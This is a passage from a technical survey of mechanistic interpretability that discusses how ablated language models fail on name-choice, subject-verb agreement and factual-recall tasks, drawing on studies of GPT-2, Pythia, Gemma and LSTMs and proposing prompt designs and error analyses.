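As the worked example showed, reversing the opening names cannot distinguish a rule of choosing the nearest name from a rule of choosing the repeated one, because in the standard prompt they are the same name. That name is also the subject of the last clause, so choosing the subject is a third possible rule. Adding other names to the prompt can separate the three rules. The first two prompts below follow the standard templates, the third follows the pattern of a test by Wang and colleagues, and the rest are proposals.

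| Prompt (the right answer is always "Mary") | Nearest | Most repeated | First | Last subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | John | Mary | John |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | John | John | John |
| Then, John and Mary went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to | John | Tie | John | John |
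| Paul stayed at home. When Mary and John went to the store, John, a friend of Anna, gave a drink to | Anna | John | Paul | John |
| Paul stayed at home with Tom. Tom was ill, and the doctor told Tom to rest. When Mary and John went to the store, John, a friend of Anna, gave a drink to | Anna | Tom | Paul | John |

In the last prompt, each of the four rules gives a different wrong name. An ablated model that outputs "Anna" is copying the nearest name, and one that outputs "John" is copying the giver. If the model picked a wrong name at random, each rule would match a quarter of the errors. Rotating the five names through the five roles gives five versions of the prompt, with each name filling each role once.

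The intact model may fail on many long prompts like this one, and the researcher has to drop those. Wang and colleagues' test with longer openings suggests that a sentence about Paul at the start does little harm. "A friend of Anna" is riskier because it stands between the giver and the answer and makes Anna a possible recipient. The S-Inhibition Heads may also attend to the repeated "Tom", as they attended to both repeated names when Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary". If too few prompts remain, the fourth prompt in the table still separates the nearest name from the repeated one, and the researcher can leave the repeated name and the last subject under a joint label.

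### Errors of the intact model

The intact model also sometimes picks "John", so fallback rates should be compared with its rate. That rate depends heavily on the prompts and the scoring.

| Prompts for GPT-2 small | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | "John" scores above "Mary" | 0.7% |
| Added sentence that repeats "John" | "John" scores above "Mary" | 0.4% |
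| Added sentence that repeats "Mary" | "John" scores above "Mary" | 23.4% |
| All 9 million or so sentences that fit the original templates with the repeated name first | The repeated name scores higher | 1.3% |
| 300 prompts in a 2026 audit | The first word generated is not the right name | 20.3% |

Repeating "Mary" makes both names occur twice, so the number of mentions no longer indicates the right one. The model still ranks the right name higher on more than three quarters of these prompts, so it must use other cues. Wang and colleagues added the control sentence about John to check whether the extra text itself affected the result.

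The errors in the full set of 9 million sentences are spread unevenly across names. When Lisa is the giver and Katie the recipient, the average logit difference is only about 0.02. GPT-2 medium makes the wrong choice on 0.04% of the same sentences. An ablation study that used many prompts with Lisa would start from a much higher error rate, which is another reason to rotate names and to compare the model's output on each prompt before and after the ablation.

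In their audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report 79.7% accuracy and describe it as within the range that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues' published figure is 99.3%, but it is for a forced choice between the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate three tokens, took the first word and counted it as right only if it was the recipient's name. Under this rule "the" and "her" are errors, even if the model gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". The right name has an average probability of 49%, so the model could often produce such outputs.

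Scoring is probably the main cause of the gap, and the pattern of failures also supports this. Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", a failure rate of 93.3%, compared with 7.5% on the rest. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, so the model probably continued with "the", which would be a frequency default in an intact model. However, Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't list the wrong words, and their names and templates differ from the original ones. Nobody has confirmed the cause by scoring the same 300 prompts both ways.

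They first suspected a different cause, a feature labelled "cryptographic keys" that was active on almost all the failures with "the keys". They had found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many candidate features. Removing the feature did not help, as accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. Across five versions of the prompt set, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but this feature was the best predictor of failure in only one. A bigram or trigram baseline would have been an easier first check.

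### When the repeated name wins during training

Early in training, some models temporarily prefer the repeated name even without ablation. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed this stage in three Pythia models. Forced-choice accuracy starts near 50%, drops well below that within the first 3,000 training steps, and later rises to near 100%. They call the lowest point the floor. The table combines their main results.

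| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the floor** | | | |
| Right name preferred | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Logit difference | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Change after replacing the copying heads | +0.804 | +0.285 | +0.381 |
| **At the floor, with the mature suppressing head transplanted** | | | |
| Right name preferred | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
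| **After training, with the suppressing head replaced** | | | |
| Right name preferred | 77.7% | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Logit difference | +1.131 | +1.337 | +1.634 |

At the floor, Pythia 160M's top token is neither "John" nor "Mary" on 98.67% of prompts, so the 31.7% does not mean that the model keeps answering "John". "John" has an average probability of 2.4% and an average rank of 14.9 in the full vocabulary, while "Mary" has an average probability of 1.2% and an average rank of 29.4. Under the labelling rules, nearly all of these outputs would need a label unrelated to copying "John".

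The preference appeared in all nine additional training runs that Dahiya and Blondin checked, with an average accuracy of 27.7%, and it persisted with new names and templates (34.2%). It isn't a sign of general damage, because the model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

#### Which heads favour the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose replacement favored the correct name, and chose 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M before measuring any effect. They replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over prompts without a repeated name, so that the replacement would not carry over the answer from any single donor prompt. The logit difference rose by 0.804, about the increase needed for the model to favor neither name, although they measured the two figures on different prompts.

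As a control, they drew 200 sets of other heads from the same layers with similar attention patterns and outputs. Replacing these sets changed the logit difference by −0.023 to +0.056, compared with +1.092 for the selected heads on the same prompts. In a second 160M model that they trained themselves, however, the control set with the largest effect nearly matched the selected heads (+0.316 compared with +0.319).

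A stricter score requires the right name to gain on an unrelated third name as well as on "John". The average change in this score was positive in all four models, but the confidence interval included zero in two of them. It is therefore safer to conclude that these heads raise "John" relative to "Mary" than that the model would find "Mary" without them.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the heads copy the name they read. They changed only what the heads read at the first "John", replacing it with the information from a prompt that had the other name there. In Pythia 160M, the logit of "John" fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257. The heads evidently copy whichever name is at that position.

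#### Nearest name or repeated name

These experiments also help separate two labels that are confounded in the standard prompt. "Nearest-token copying" doesn't fit the floor well, because the heads copy from the first mention of "John", and the nearest mention is the second. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal state at one position with a random vector of the same size, the logit difference rose by 2.152 if that position was the first mention and by only 0.920 if it was the second.

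Nor does the model seem to give a special bonus to repeated names. Dahiya and Blondin measured a name's logit z with the name at both positions, at one, or at neither:

I = z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀

The first index is 1 if the name is at the first position, and the second index is 1 if it is at the second. The interaction I was −1.052, so two mentions raise the logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. A bonus for repetition would have made I positive. Perhaps the early model copies names from earlier in the prompt and chooses "John" more often because it appears twice. Consistent with this, changing the second "John" to a third name raised accuracy from 30.9% to 50.4%.

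The early model contains information about the repetition, but this doesn't yet prevent the wrong preference. *Detection Without Suppression*, a conference abstract on the same stage of training, reports that a simple classifier can tell from the model's state at the second mention whether the name is a repeat, with 99% accuracy. However, a similar classifier reaches about 89% in a model with random weights, so the 99% is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

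#### Suppression and its removal

The early model lacks a head that suppresses the repeated name. In the fully trained Pythia 160M, the most important such head gives 93.4% of its attention to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. At the floor, the same head gives the second "John" only 0.9% of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's trained weights into the floor model and changed nothing else. The preference reversed in all three models, and this one head closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the mature logit difference. Copying eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 10.7%. Making the early head's output 16 times larger raised accuracy in Pythia 160M only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the head had to learn a new operation.

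The last rows of the table suggest that ablating the suppressing head in a trained model does not bring the early preference back. With the head replaced, Pythia 160M, the smallest model, still preferred the right name over "John" on 77.7% of prompts (the 0.78 that Dahiya and Blondin report), and Pythia 1B, the largest, did so on 99.3%. The rest of the model had also changed since the floor. Replacing the 21 early copying heads had a much smaller effect later in training and no longer consistently helped the right name.

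Dahiya and Blondin made a larger intervention in the trained Pythia 160M, replacing the state at the second "John". The logit difference fell from 3.790 to about −0.33, whether the replacement came from a matched prompt or was random. This is similar to the 0.24 left in GPT-2 small's isolated circuit without its S-Inhibition Heads. In both models, when the information that "John" is a repeat is lost, the two names have nearly equal logits on average. These results are better evidence about ablated models than the training stage is, and they give little support to a strong fallback to the repeated name.

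### Choosing among three colours

A wrong choice between only two names gives little information, but the Colored Objects task offers three candidates. A typical prompt gives one solved example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested GPT-2 medium on 1,000 such prompts. It was right on only 49.6%, but its top token was always one of the three colours in the question, so every error was one of the other two colours.

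The colour-task circuit shares 25 of its 32 most important heads with the same model's name circuit, but its movers copy colours instead of names. The main difference is the information the movers use to select what to copy. Inhibition heads provide the name to avoid in the name task, while heads called content gatherers provide the object the question is about in the colour task.

To check this, Merullo and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the relevant words in the question, which cut off the content gatherers' source. Accuracy fell to 35%, and they concluded that the model was choosing among the three colours roughly at random. That is plausible, but a model that always chose the last colour would also score about 33% if the questions asked about each object equally often. Comparing the wrong outputs with a nearest-colour rule and a first-colour rule would show whether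 the model was choosing at random. Each prompt has two wrong colours, so when a rule predicts a wrong colour, random errors would match it half the time.

The inhibition heads partly explain the intact model's errors. They were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave the movers no useful signal. Forcing three inhibition heads and the negative head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new errors. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative head gave 78.1%.

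This was a repair rather than an ablation, and the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Still, it suggests that a model that loses its inhibition signal but can still copy will output words of the right type but choose badly among them. If the name task works the same way, ablating the S-Inhibition Heads should barely change the total probability of all names and affect only how the model divides it among them.

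### Retrieving paired items

To answer a question about the pencil, a model has to connect "pencil" with "blue". Researchers call this binding. The patching experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, described earlier, distinguish three ways to retrieve a bound item: by its position in the list, by the name it goes with, or by a pointer to the item itself. GPT-2 small's inhibition signal also combines position with identity, but it helps the model avoid a name rather than find one.

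Ablating one of these mechanisms should leave the others intact, so the expected errors depend on which one is ablated. If the model can no longer use the name but still has a rough sense of position, it should choose neighbours of the right item. Most of the "mixed" outputs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in long lists look like this. If the model loses position but can still use the name, accuracy may hardly change. If it loses both, it might guess or choose the last item.

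A label such as "wrong item from the list" would hide these differences. It is more useful to record how far the chosen item is from the right one:

d = place of the chosen item − place of the right item

In a list of n items, a random wrong choice is next to the correct item with probability 2/(n − 1), as long as the correct item isn't at either end. For a list of 20, that is about 10.5%. If 40 of 100 errors were next to the correct item (an invented figure), the chance-corrected rate would be (0.40 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105), or 0.33, which would suggest imprecise positional retrieval. If the model instead always chose the last item, the distance between its choice and the correct item would change with the correct item's position, so the researcher has to vary that position to distinguish the two explanations.

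## Subject-verb agreement: nearest noun or default number

In the agreement task, a model cannot copy its answer from the prompt. "The keys to the cabinet" contains no verb, so a model that falls back on the nearest noun has to produce a new word, such as "is", that matches the number of "cabinet". People also make this mistake, which is known as agreement attraction. They often continue "the key to the cabinets" with "are", as Timkey and Linzen explain in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023).

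An ablated model that has lost the subject's number might make the verb agree with the nearest noun, or it might output a singular verb whatever the nouns are. Both tendencies lead to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", so we can't distinguish them with this standard prompt.

### The four conditions

Varying whether each noun is singular or plural separates the two tendencies. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) use four conditions in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, each named by the number of the subject and then the number of the noun between subject and verb. They call the second noun an attractor even when it has the same number as the subject.

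| Condition | Prompt | Right verb | Agree with the nearest noun | Default to singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | The key to the cabinet | Singular | Singular | Singular |
| SP | The key to the cabinets | Singular | Plural (error) | Singular |
| PS | The keys to the cabinet | Plural | Singular (error) | Singular (error) |
| PP | The keys to the cabinets | Plural | Plural | Singular (error) |

An error in SP suggests that the model is making the verb agree with the nearest noun, and an error in PP suggests that it is defaulting to the singular. An error in PS fits both explanations. Neither explains errors in SS, which suggest guessing, damage or a default to the plural. A plural default would also cause errors in SP.

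With equal numbers of prompts in each condition, both rules give 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing between the two verb forms. On a test set with only SP and PS prompts, nearest-noun agreement gives 0%, but the default number and random guessing still give 50%.

### An example with counts

Suppose that 100 prompts in each condition remain after a researcher drops those the intact model gets wrong. After the ablation, the model makes 5 errors in SS, 35 in SP, 50 in PS and 20 in PP (invented figures). The simplest analysis assumes that on each prompt the model does one of four things: it agrees with the subject, agrees with the nearest noun (on a share n of prompts), defaults to the singular (share d) or guesses (share g, with half the guesses wrong). The expected error rates are then:

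SS = g/2

SP = n + g/2

PS = n + d + g/2

PP = d + g/2

So n = SP − SS = 0.30, d = PP − SS = 0.15 and g = 0.10, and the model still agrees with the subject on the remaining 45% of prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% intervals are about 0.20 to 0.40 for n and 0.06 to 0.24 for d. The same calculation on matched random ablations would show how much of each tendency appears after any damage.

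There are four error rates and only three unknowns, so the data can also contradict the model. PS should equal SP + PP − SS, which is 50 here. If the researcher had found 80 errors in PS, the two tendencies would probably be combining within a single prompt, and an additive formula would fit better:

z = b + s·S + a·A

In the equation z = sS + aA + b, z is the logit of the plural verb minus the logit of the singular one. S is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and A is the same for the nearest noun. A negative b means the model defaults to the singular. If an ablation reduces s to zero, the model follows the nearest noun when a is larger than the size of b, and always uses the default verb form when a is smaller.

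### Copying a number instead of a word

A forced choice between "is" and "are" has the same limitation as one between two names. In SP and PS, every error agrees with the nearest noun, even if the model is guessing, so the researcher has to compare error rates between conditions. Over the whole set, chance agreement with the nearest noun is also high, at 50%. If 70% of an ablated model's choices agree with the nearest noun, the chance-corrected score is 0.4.

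In this task, nearest-token copying repeats the noun's number, which many verbs can express. Adding up the probabilities of several singular forms ("is", "was", "has") and several plural ones ("are", "were", "have") is therefore better than relying on one pair. Verbs such as "had", "said" and "will" have the same form for both numbers and need a separate category. Otherwise, a switch from "are" to "had" after ablation would look like an agreement error.

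A default to the singular is also easy to confuse with a preference for common words, because "is" is more common than "are". Other verbs can distinguish the two. In the training text for Jumelet and colleagues' network, the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as frequent as the singular forms, presumably because a plural form like "greet" is also the infinitive. Word frequency is therefore a poor explanation if a model outputs "greets" after a plural subject.

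### Known agreement circuits

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, looked for the components that carry the subject's number in Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number and copied activations from one run into the other. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any attention head at the final position. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separate along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block responds to this signal, promoting "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and "is" and "has" when it is negative.

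The direction they found in English sentences also affects verb number in Spanish. Adding it to the head's output switched the model's preference from singular to plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting it did the reverse. In the example they give, the other top tokens stayed mostly the same, so the switch was not due to general damage to the model. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, steering fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects. A bias towards the singular could explain the asymmetry, but so could a steering strength that was too low in one direction.

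Steering inserts the opposite number, so it shows that the signal controls the verb but not what the model does without the signal. Ablation comes closer to showing the latter. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026) followed agreement through the training of Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M. Pythia 1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but its circuit continued to change. At step 2,000, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to account for half of the effect, compared with 31 at the end. Two heads in layer 15 carried the number early on, before a head in layer 13 took over most of that role. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller runs, so a circuit from one checkpoint may not work in another.

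Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for the final Pythia 1B. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond to plural nouns, the head carries the number to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there make the verb forms more or less likely. They replaced each component's output with its average over training prompts and measured the agreement gap, which is the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one.

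| Component ablated | Agreement gap left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | |
| Whole circuit | 0.76 | 78% |
| The head and all neurons in the layers and positions considered | 0.58 | 83% |
| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% |
| One direction in the head's output | 1.01 | 71% |
| The other 255 directions in that output | 3.64 | −4.5% |

The circuit does nearly as much as a set of neurons about 6,000 times as large. A single direction accounts for the head's whole contribution. Five of the eight neurons at the end of the prompt work against the right verb, much like the Negative Name Movers in the name circuit. Ablating all five raised the gap by 24.7%.

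The average gap is still positive after the circuit is ablated, so on average the model still prefers the right number. Some of this preference probably comes from one of the old heads in layer 15, which still carries part of the signal. The fall in the average gap from 3.48 to 0.76 shows how much influence the subject lost, but not whether the ablated model's errors follow the nearest noun or a default number. This is because each test sentence appears with both a singular and a plural subject. In the additive formula, a default b raises the gap for one kind of subject and lowers it by the same amount for the other, so it cancels in the average. The nearest noun's effect a also cancels if the second nouns are balanced, which leaves only the subject's effect s.

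The intact model has almost no default number. Its average gap was 3.61 for singular subjects and 3.35 for plural ones, which puts b at about −0.13. Yao and colleagues don't give the same split for the ablated circuit, although reporting it would add only one line to their results.

Their other sentence types offer weak evidence that the ablated model agrees with the nearest noun. In prompts such as "The guard", which have no second noun, the gap was 6.49 and the ablation removed 67% of it, leaving about 2.1. The subject is also the nearest noun in these prompts, so a model that agreed with the nearest noun would still be right. The larger remainder fits this explanation, but it could also arise because the subject and the prediction share a position, which changes how the circuit works.

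### What different ablations should leave behind

In "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", where that noun's number is already available. Ablating a head that brings in the number of "keys" leaves the number of "cabinet" in place, so the model will most likely make the verb agree with the nearest noun. An ablation that stops the model from working out the number of any noun removes both numbers, and should leave only a default number or noise.

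The value that replaces a neuron's activation can also create a default number. One of the ten neurons at the subject's position in Yao and colleagues' circuit has an average activation of −0.10 on singular nouns, 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns. Setting this neuron to zero barely changes its activation on singular subjects, but moves it close to the singular value on plural subjects. The other nine neurons behave similarly. Zeroing all ten should therefore cause errors mainly on plural subjects (PS and PP), which is the same pattern as a default to the singular. Mean ablation, which Yao and colleagues used, sets each neuron about halfway between its singular and plural values.

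It is debatable whether the result of zeroing these neurons would be an artefact. They seem to represent the singular as the absence of a plural signal, so removing that signal might well show how the model treats a noun whose number is unclear. Checking whether the singular default also appears under mean ablation would help to decide.

### Ablations in GPT-2

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran both kinds of ablation in two sizes of GPT-2. Working on one attention or MLP block at a time, they trained a mask to select weights whose combined output is similar for subjects of the same number and different for subjects of different numbers. They ablated the selected weights and checked whether "is" or "are" had the higher logit.

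In GPT-2 small, ablating a circuit in layer 6's attention block substantially reduced agreement, both on sentences like those used to find it and on sentences with two intervening nouns. Ablating random sets of the same size did not. They also list the 15 most probable next tokens for two prompts, which is some of the most direct evidence about fallbacks in this task:

| Prompt | Verb forms that lost ground | Verb forms that gained ground |
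|---|---|---|
| The surgeons behind the dancer | "were" fell from third to fifteenth; "are" and "have" left the list | "is" entered; "was" rose |
| The book from the executives | "was" and "is" left the list | "were" and "are" entered |

In both prompts, the verbs shifted towards the number of the nearest noun. The second prompt is more informative because it is an SP case, where a default to the singular predicts no plural verbs. But two prompts can't establish a rate, and no verb was the top token for either prompt, before or after the ablation.

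The results for GPT-2 medium are evidence against a single removable agreement circuit. Lepori and colleagues found no circuit there whose ablation substantially reduced agreement, although ablating those in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18 caused small drops. They suggest that several blocks compute the subject's number redundantly. That is plausible, but they searched only one block at a time, so they could also have missed a single circuit spread over several blocks. Ablating the candidates in layers 7 and 18 together would be a useful next test.

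Grammatical number was easier to remove. Lepori and colleagues also searched for weights that compute the number of the second noun, and found them in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small and the second MLP block of GPT-2 medium. Ablating these weights brought agreement with the subject close to chance in both models, while ablating random sets of weights had little effect. The ablation probably removed the number of every noun, so the models were more likely guessing or using a default number than agreeing with the nearest noun. Error counts for each of the four conditions would distinguish these explanations.

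### Default number in recurrent networks

The best evidence for a default number comes from LSTMs, an older kind of model. Jumelet and colleagues studied one trained on Wikipedia, using test sentences from Lakretz and colleagues (2019). Lakretz and colleagues had traced agreement in LSTMs to particular components, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà cite that work as causal evidence for agreement neurons.

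Jumelet and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a prediction come from the subject and which come from the network's intercepts, the constants it adds regardless of the sentence. They split each internal state into the part from a chosen source and the part from everything else, and carried both forward to the output. They could then score the verbs using only one part. The table converts their accuracies into error rates.

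| Source of the prediction | SS | SP | PS | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.8% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Intercepts only | 0.2% | 1.2% | 100% | 93.0% |

The second row shows an almost pure default to the singular. The equations from the invented example give a d of about 0.93 and an n of 0.01. When Jumelet and colleagues excluded the intercepts and kept only the subject's contribution, the preference reversed, with accuracy near 100% for plural subjects but only 60.5% in SP. They concluded that the network predicts the singular by default and predicts a plural only when there is explicit evidence for one.

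This analysis decomposes the intact network rather than ablating it, and its results depend on how one divides credit between interacting terms. Dividing the credit differently lowers SS accuracy without the intercepts from 72.7% to 14.8%. The intercept-only results barely change, so the default doesn't depend on that choice.

The whole network, by contrast, makes errors almost entirely when the two nouns differ in number, and more often in SP than in PS. A default to the singular would by itself make PS harder. Perhaps a plural noun in the middle adds a plural signal, while a singular noun adds little. Human attraction errors show a similar asymmetry. But singular nouns can also cause errors. When a person's name came between a plural subject and its verb, the same LSTM was wrong 31.1% of the time.

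Transformers also show a singular preference early in training. At steps 256 and 512, all the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues tested preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. Their accuracy score counts a pair of sentences as correct only if the model gets both the singular and plural versions right, so a model that always prefers the singular scores 0% instead of 50%. This preference may simply reflect word frequency. By the end of training, Pythia 1B was wrong on about 10 of 192 pairs, all of which had a second noun that differed in number from the subject. The early errors therefore fit a singular default and the late ones fit attraction, but neither shows what the trained model does when its circuit is ablated.

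*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) offers weaker evidence. Africa kept a small set of heads in GPT-2 small and resampled the rest. For subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a 23-head circuit chose the plural verb on 53% of prompts, compared with 88% for the full model. Defaulting to the singular and agreeing with "Bob" would both produce singular verbs here, but guessing would also give a score of about 50%. Africa is sceptical of conclusions from these low scores because the search may have missed important heads.

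None of these transformer studies reports an ablated model's errors separately for SS, SP, PS and PP, so it is still unknown whether ablated transformers share the LSTM's default. Existing circuits and prompts could be used to test this.

### Distance between the nearest noun and the verb

"Agree with the nearest noun" may also be too broad a description. Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023), in *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, compared sentences such as "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs" and "The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs". "Journalists" is the last noun before the verb in both sentences, but it comes directly before the verb only in the first.

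Zacharopoulos and colleagues tested 54 people and two transformers, GPT-Neo 1.3B and a version of T5 trained to correct grammar. Their main analysis covers the 34 people who passed the accuracy checks. Both models performed near chance when the interfering noun was next to the verb and better when it was further away. People also did worse with the adjacent noun but mostly overcame the interference. A strict nearest-noun rule predicts the same errors at both distances. The results fit a preference for familiar word pairs better, since "journalists climb" sounds more natural than "journalists climbs". The researchers propose this explanation but note that a fading memory of the noun could have the same effect. They used only five sentences per combination of conditions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

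Word pairs can't explain every attraction error, because people also make them when the other noun comes before the subject, as in "The players that the teacher encourage". Prompts like this are useful for testing ablated models because the first noun isn't the verb's subject, unlike in the four standard conditions.

| Prompt (the right verb is always singular) | Nearest noun | Usual continuation of the last word | First noun | Default to singular |
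|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer who knows the happy young journalists | Plural | Plural | Singular | Singular |
| The writer who knows the journalists the most | Plural | No clear number | Singular | Singular |
| The players that the teacher | Singular | Singular | Plural | Singular |

An ablated model that makes many errors on the first prompt and few on the second is probably following word pairs. If it makes many errors on both, the nearest-noun label is more accurate. Errors on the third prompt suggest a positional choice or a more general confusion between the two nouns.

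### Detecting degradation

In this task, a top token that isn't a verb doesn't by itself show that ablation degraded the model, because the intact model's top token often isn't a verb either. For Lepori and colleagues' two prompts, the top tokens were "'s" and "of" both before and after the ablation. The token "'s" is also ambiguous, because it can be a possessive or short for "is".

The probabilities show the same pattern. Pythia 1B's average loss on the correct verb was 4.05 in Yao and colleagues' sentences with a prepositional phrase, a typical probability of 1.7%. In sentences from Wikipedia it was 2.08, or about 12.5%. Keeping only prompts where the intact model's top token is a correct verb would exclude many artificial prompts, so natural sentences are probably a better source. Adding an adverb such as "often" should make a verb more likely, but it also changes the circuit's role.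 When Yao and colleagues inserted the opposite grammatical number into the circuit, the model's preference moved 83% of the way to the other verb in the standard prompts, but only 42% when an adverb came before the verb.

It is more useful to measure the total probability of all verbs marked for number and the plural's share of that total, as in the name task. A large fall in the total suggests damage, or at least a shift to other kinds of continuation. If the total is stable but the share changes, the model can still produce a verb, but the ablation has changed how likely that verb is to be plural.

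The loss on the right verb depends on both the total probability of verbs and how it is split between the singular and plural forms. Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP block at the subject's position from their circuit because ablating it was broadly destructive, raising this loss by 0.82. Ablating the sixth block lowered it by only 0.01. But if the model lost the subject's number and divided its probability evenly between the two verb forms, the loss would rise by about 0.66 even if verbs remained just as likely. Much of the apparent damage could therefore be a loss of number, which would fit Lepori and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 computes number in its earliest MLP blocks. Measuring the total probability of verbs before and after the ablation would show whether this is the case.

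## Factual recall: common answers, copied context and related facts

If an ablated model outputs "London" after "France has the capital city of", it may be giving the most common answer to questions about capitals, or it may be retrieving the capital of a neighbouring country instead of France's. If the prompt also mentions London, the model may have copied it. Even "Paris" doesn't show that the model can still recall the fact, because "Paris" is also a common answer.

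### Subject heads and relation heads

A recall prompt has a subject ("France") and a relation ("has the capital city of"). Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia 2.8B combines the two. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens (it was usually first). They measured how much each component adds directly to each token's logit. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so they could also split its contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

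In subject heads, the subject contributes at least ten times as much support for the right answer as the relation does. These heads promote facts about the subject whatever the question is; for example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". In relation heads, the ratio is reversed, and they promote many typical answers, such as a range of cities, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads draw on both. Like relation heads, the MLP blocks at the final position mostly promote typical answers.

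Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%, leaving aside a few components that work against that answer. None of these has to pick out the right answer by itself. The right answer gets the highest logit because both the subject and the relation promote it, which is why Chughtai and colleagues call the mechanism additive.

The intact model's second- and third-ranked predictions fit this account. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Belgium" is a typical answer to the question, and "Paris" is a fact about the tower.

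### What should remain without the subject

In simplified form, the additive account gives the logit of token k as:

z_k = b_k + u_k(subject) + v_k(relation)

Here b_k is a constant, u_k is what the subject adds and v_k is what the relation adds. Removing the subject's contribution leaves:

ŷ = argmax_k [ b_k + v_k(relation) ]

The subject no longer appears in the formula, so the model should give the same answer for every subject. Removing the relation's contribution should instead make the answer depend only on the subject. The table shows both cases for "France has the capital city of", using invented values and setting all constants to zero.

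| Token | Added by the subject | Added by the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| London | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| French | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The intact model outputs "Paris". Without the subject, it outputs "London", a common default answer for this type of question. Without the relation, it outputs "French".

This prediction is stricter than "the model will output some well-known capital". Across prompts about 50 countries, nearly all the ablated model's outputs should be the same city. Outputs drawn from capitals in general, or from each country's neighbours, would include many different cities. Because the rule predicts the same token every time, the chance estimate has to come from matched random ablations.

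Chughtai and colleagues measured how ablation changed the loss on the right answer. To limit self-repair, they removed only the direct contribution of each group of heads to the output. For capitals, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss by 67%, from 1.41 to about 2.36, and removing the relation heads' contribution raised it by 206%, to about 4.32. The typical probability of the right capital fell from 24% to 9% in the first case and to about 1% in the second. The larger effect of the relation heads makes sense, since without them every city becomes less likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary. But they didn't record which tokens appeared after an ablation, and the loss doesn't show whether "London" replaced the right capital in the first case or "French" did in the second.

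Ablating the subject heads also preserves much of the subject's influence, because mixed heads read the subject too. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, earlier layers also copy information about the subject to the relation words, where relation heads can read it. One such head promoted the right sport for each athlete while attending only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports whoever the athlete was, as the formula predicts. This result describes one head's contribution, not the model's output.

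A clean test should therefore block attention to the subject from every later position and put the subject first in the prompt. In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the vector at "France" can also contain information about the relation. The prompt "France has the capital city of" avoids this.

### Recalled facts and lucky defaults

Some correct answers never depended on the subject. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) checked 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study recall. For 510 of these facts, they found signs that the model could have reached the answer by a shortcut.

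The PRISM method builds sets of prompts for four kinds of completion, distinguished by whether the model is completing a fact at all, whether it gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded, and whether a shortcut could explain that answer. GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B each have their own sets, built from seven relations with at least five wordings per relation.

| Class | Subjects | Requirements for the prediction | Example from GPT-2 XL |
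|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | None, but the original text must not continue with a capital letter or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" |
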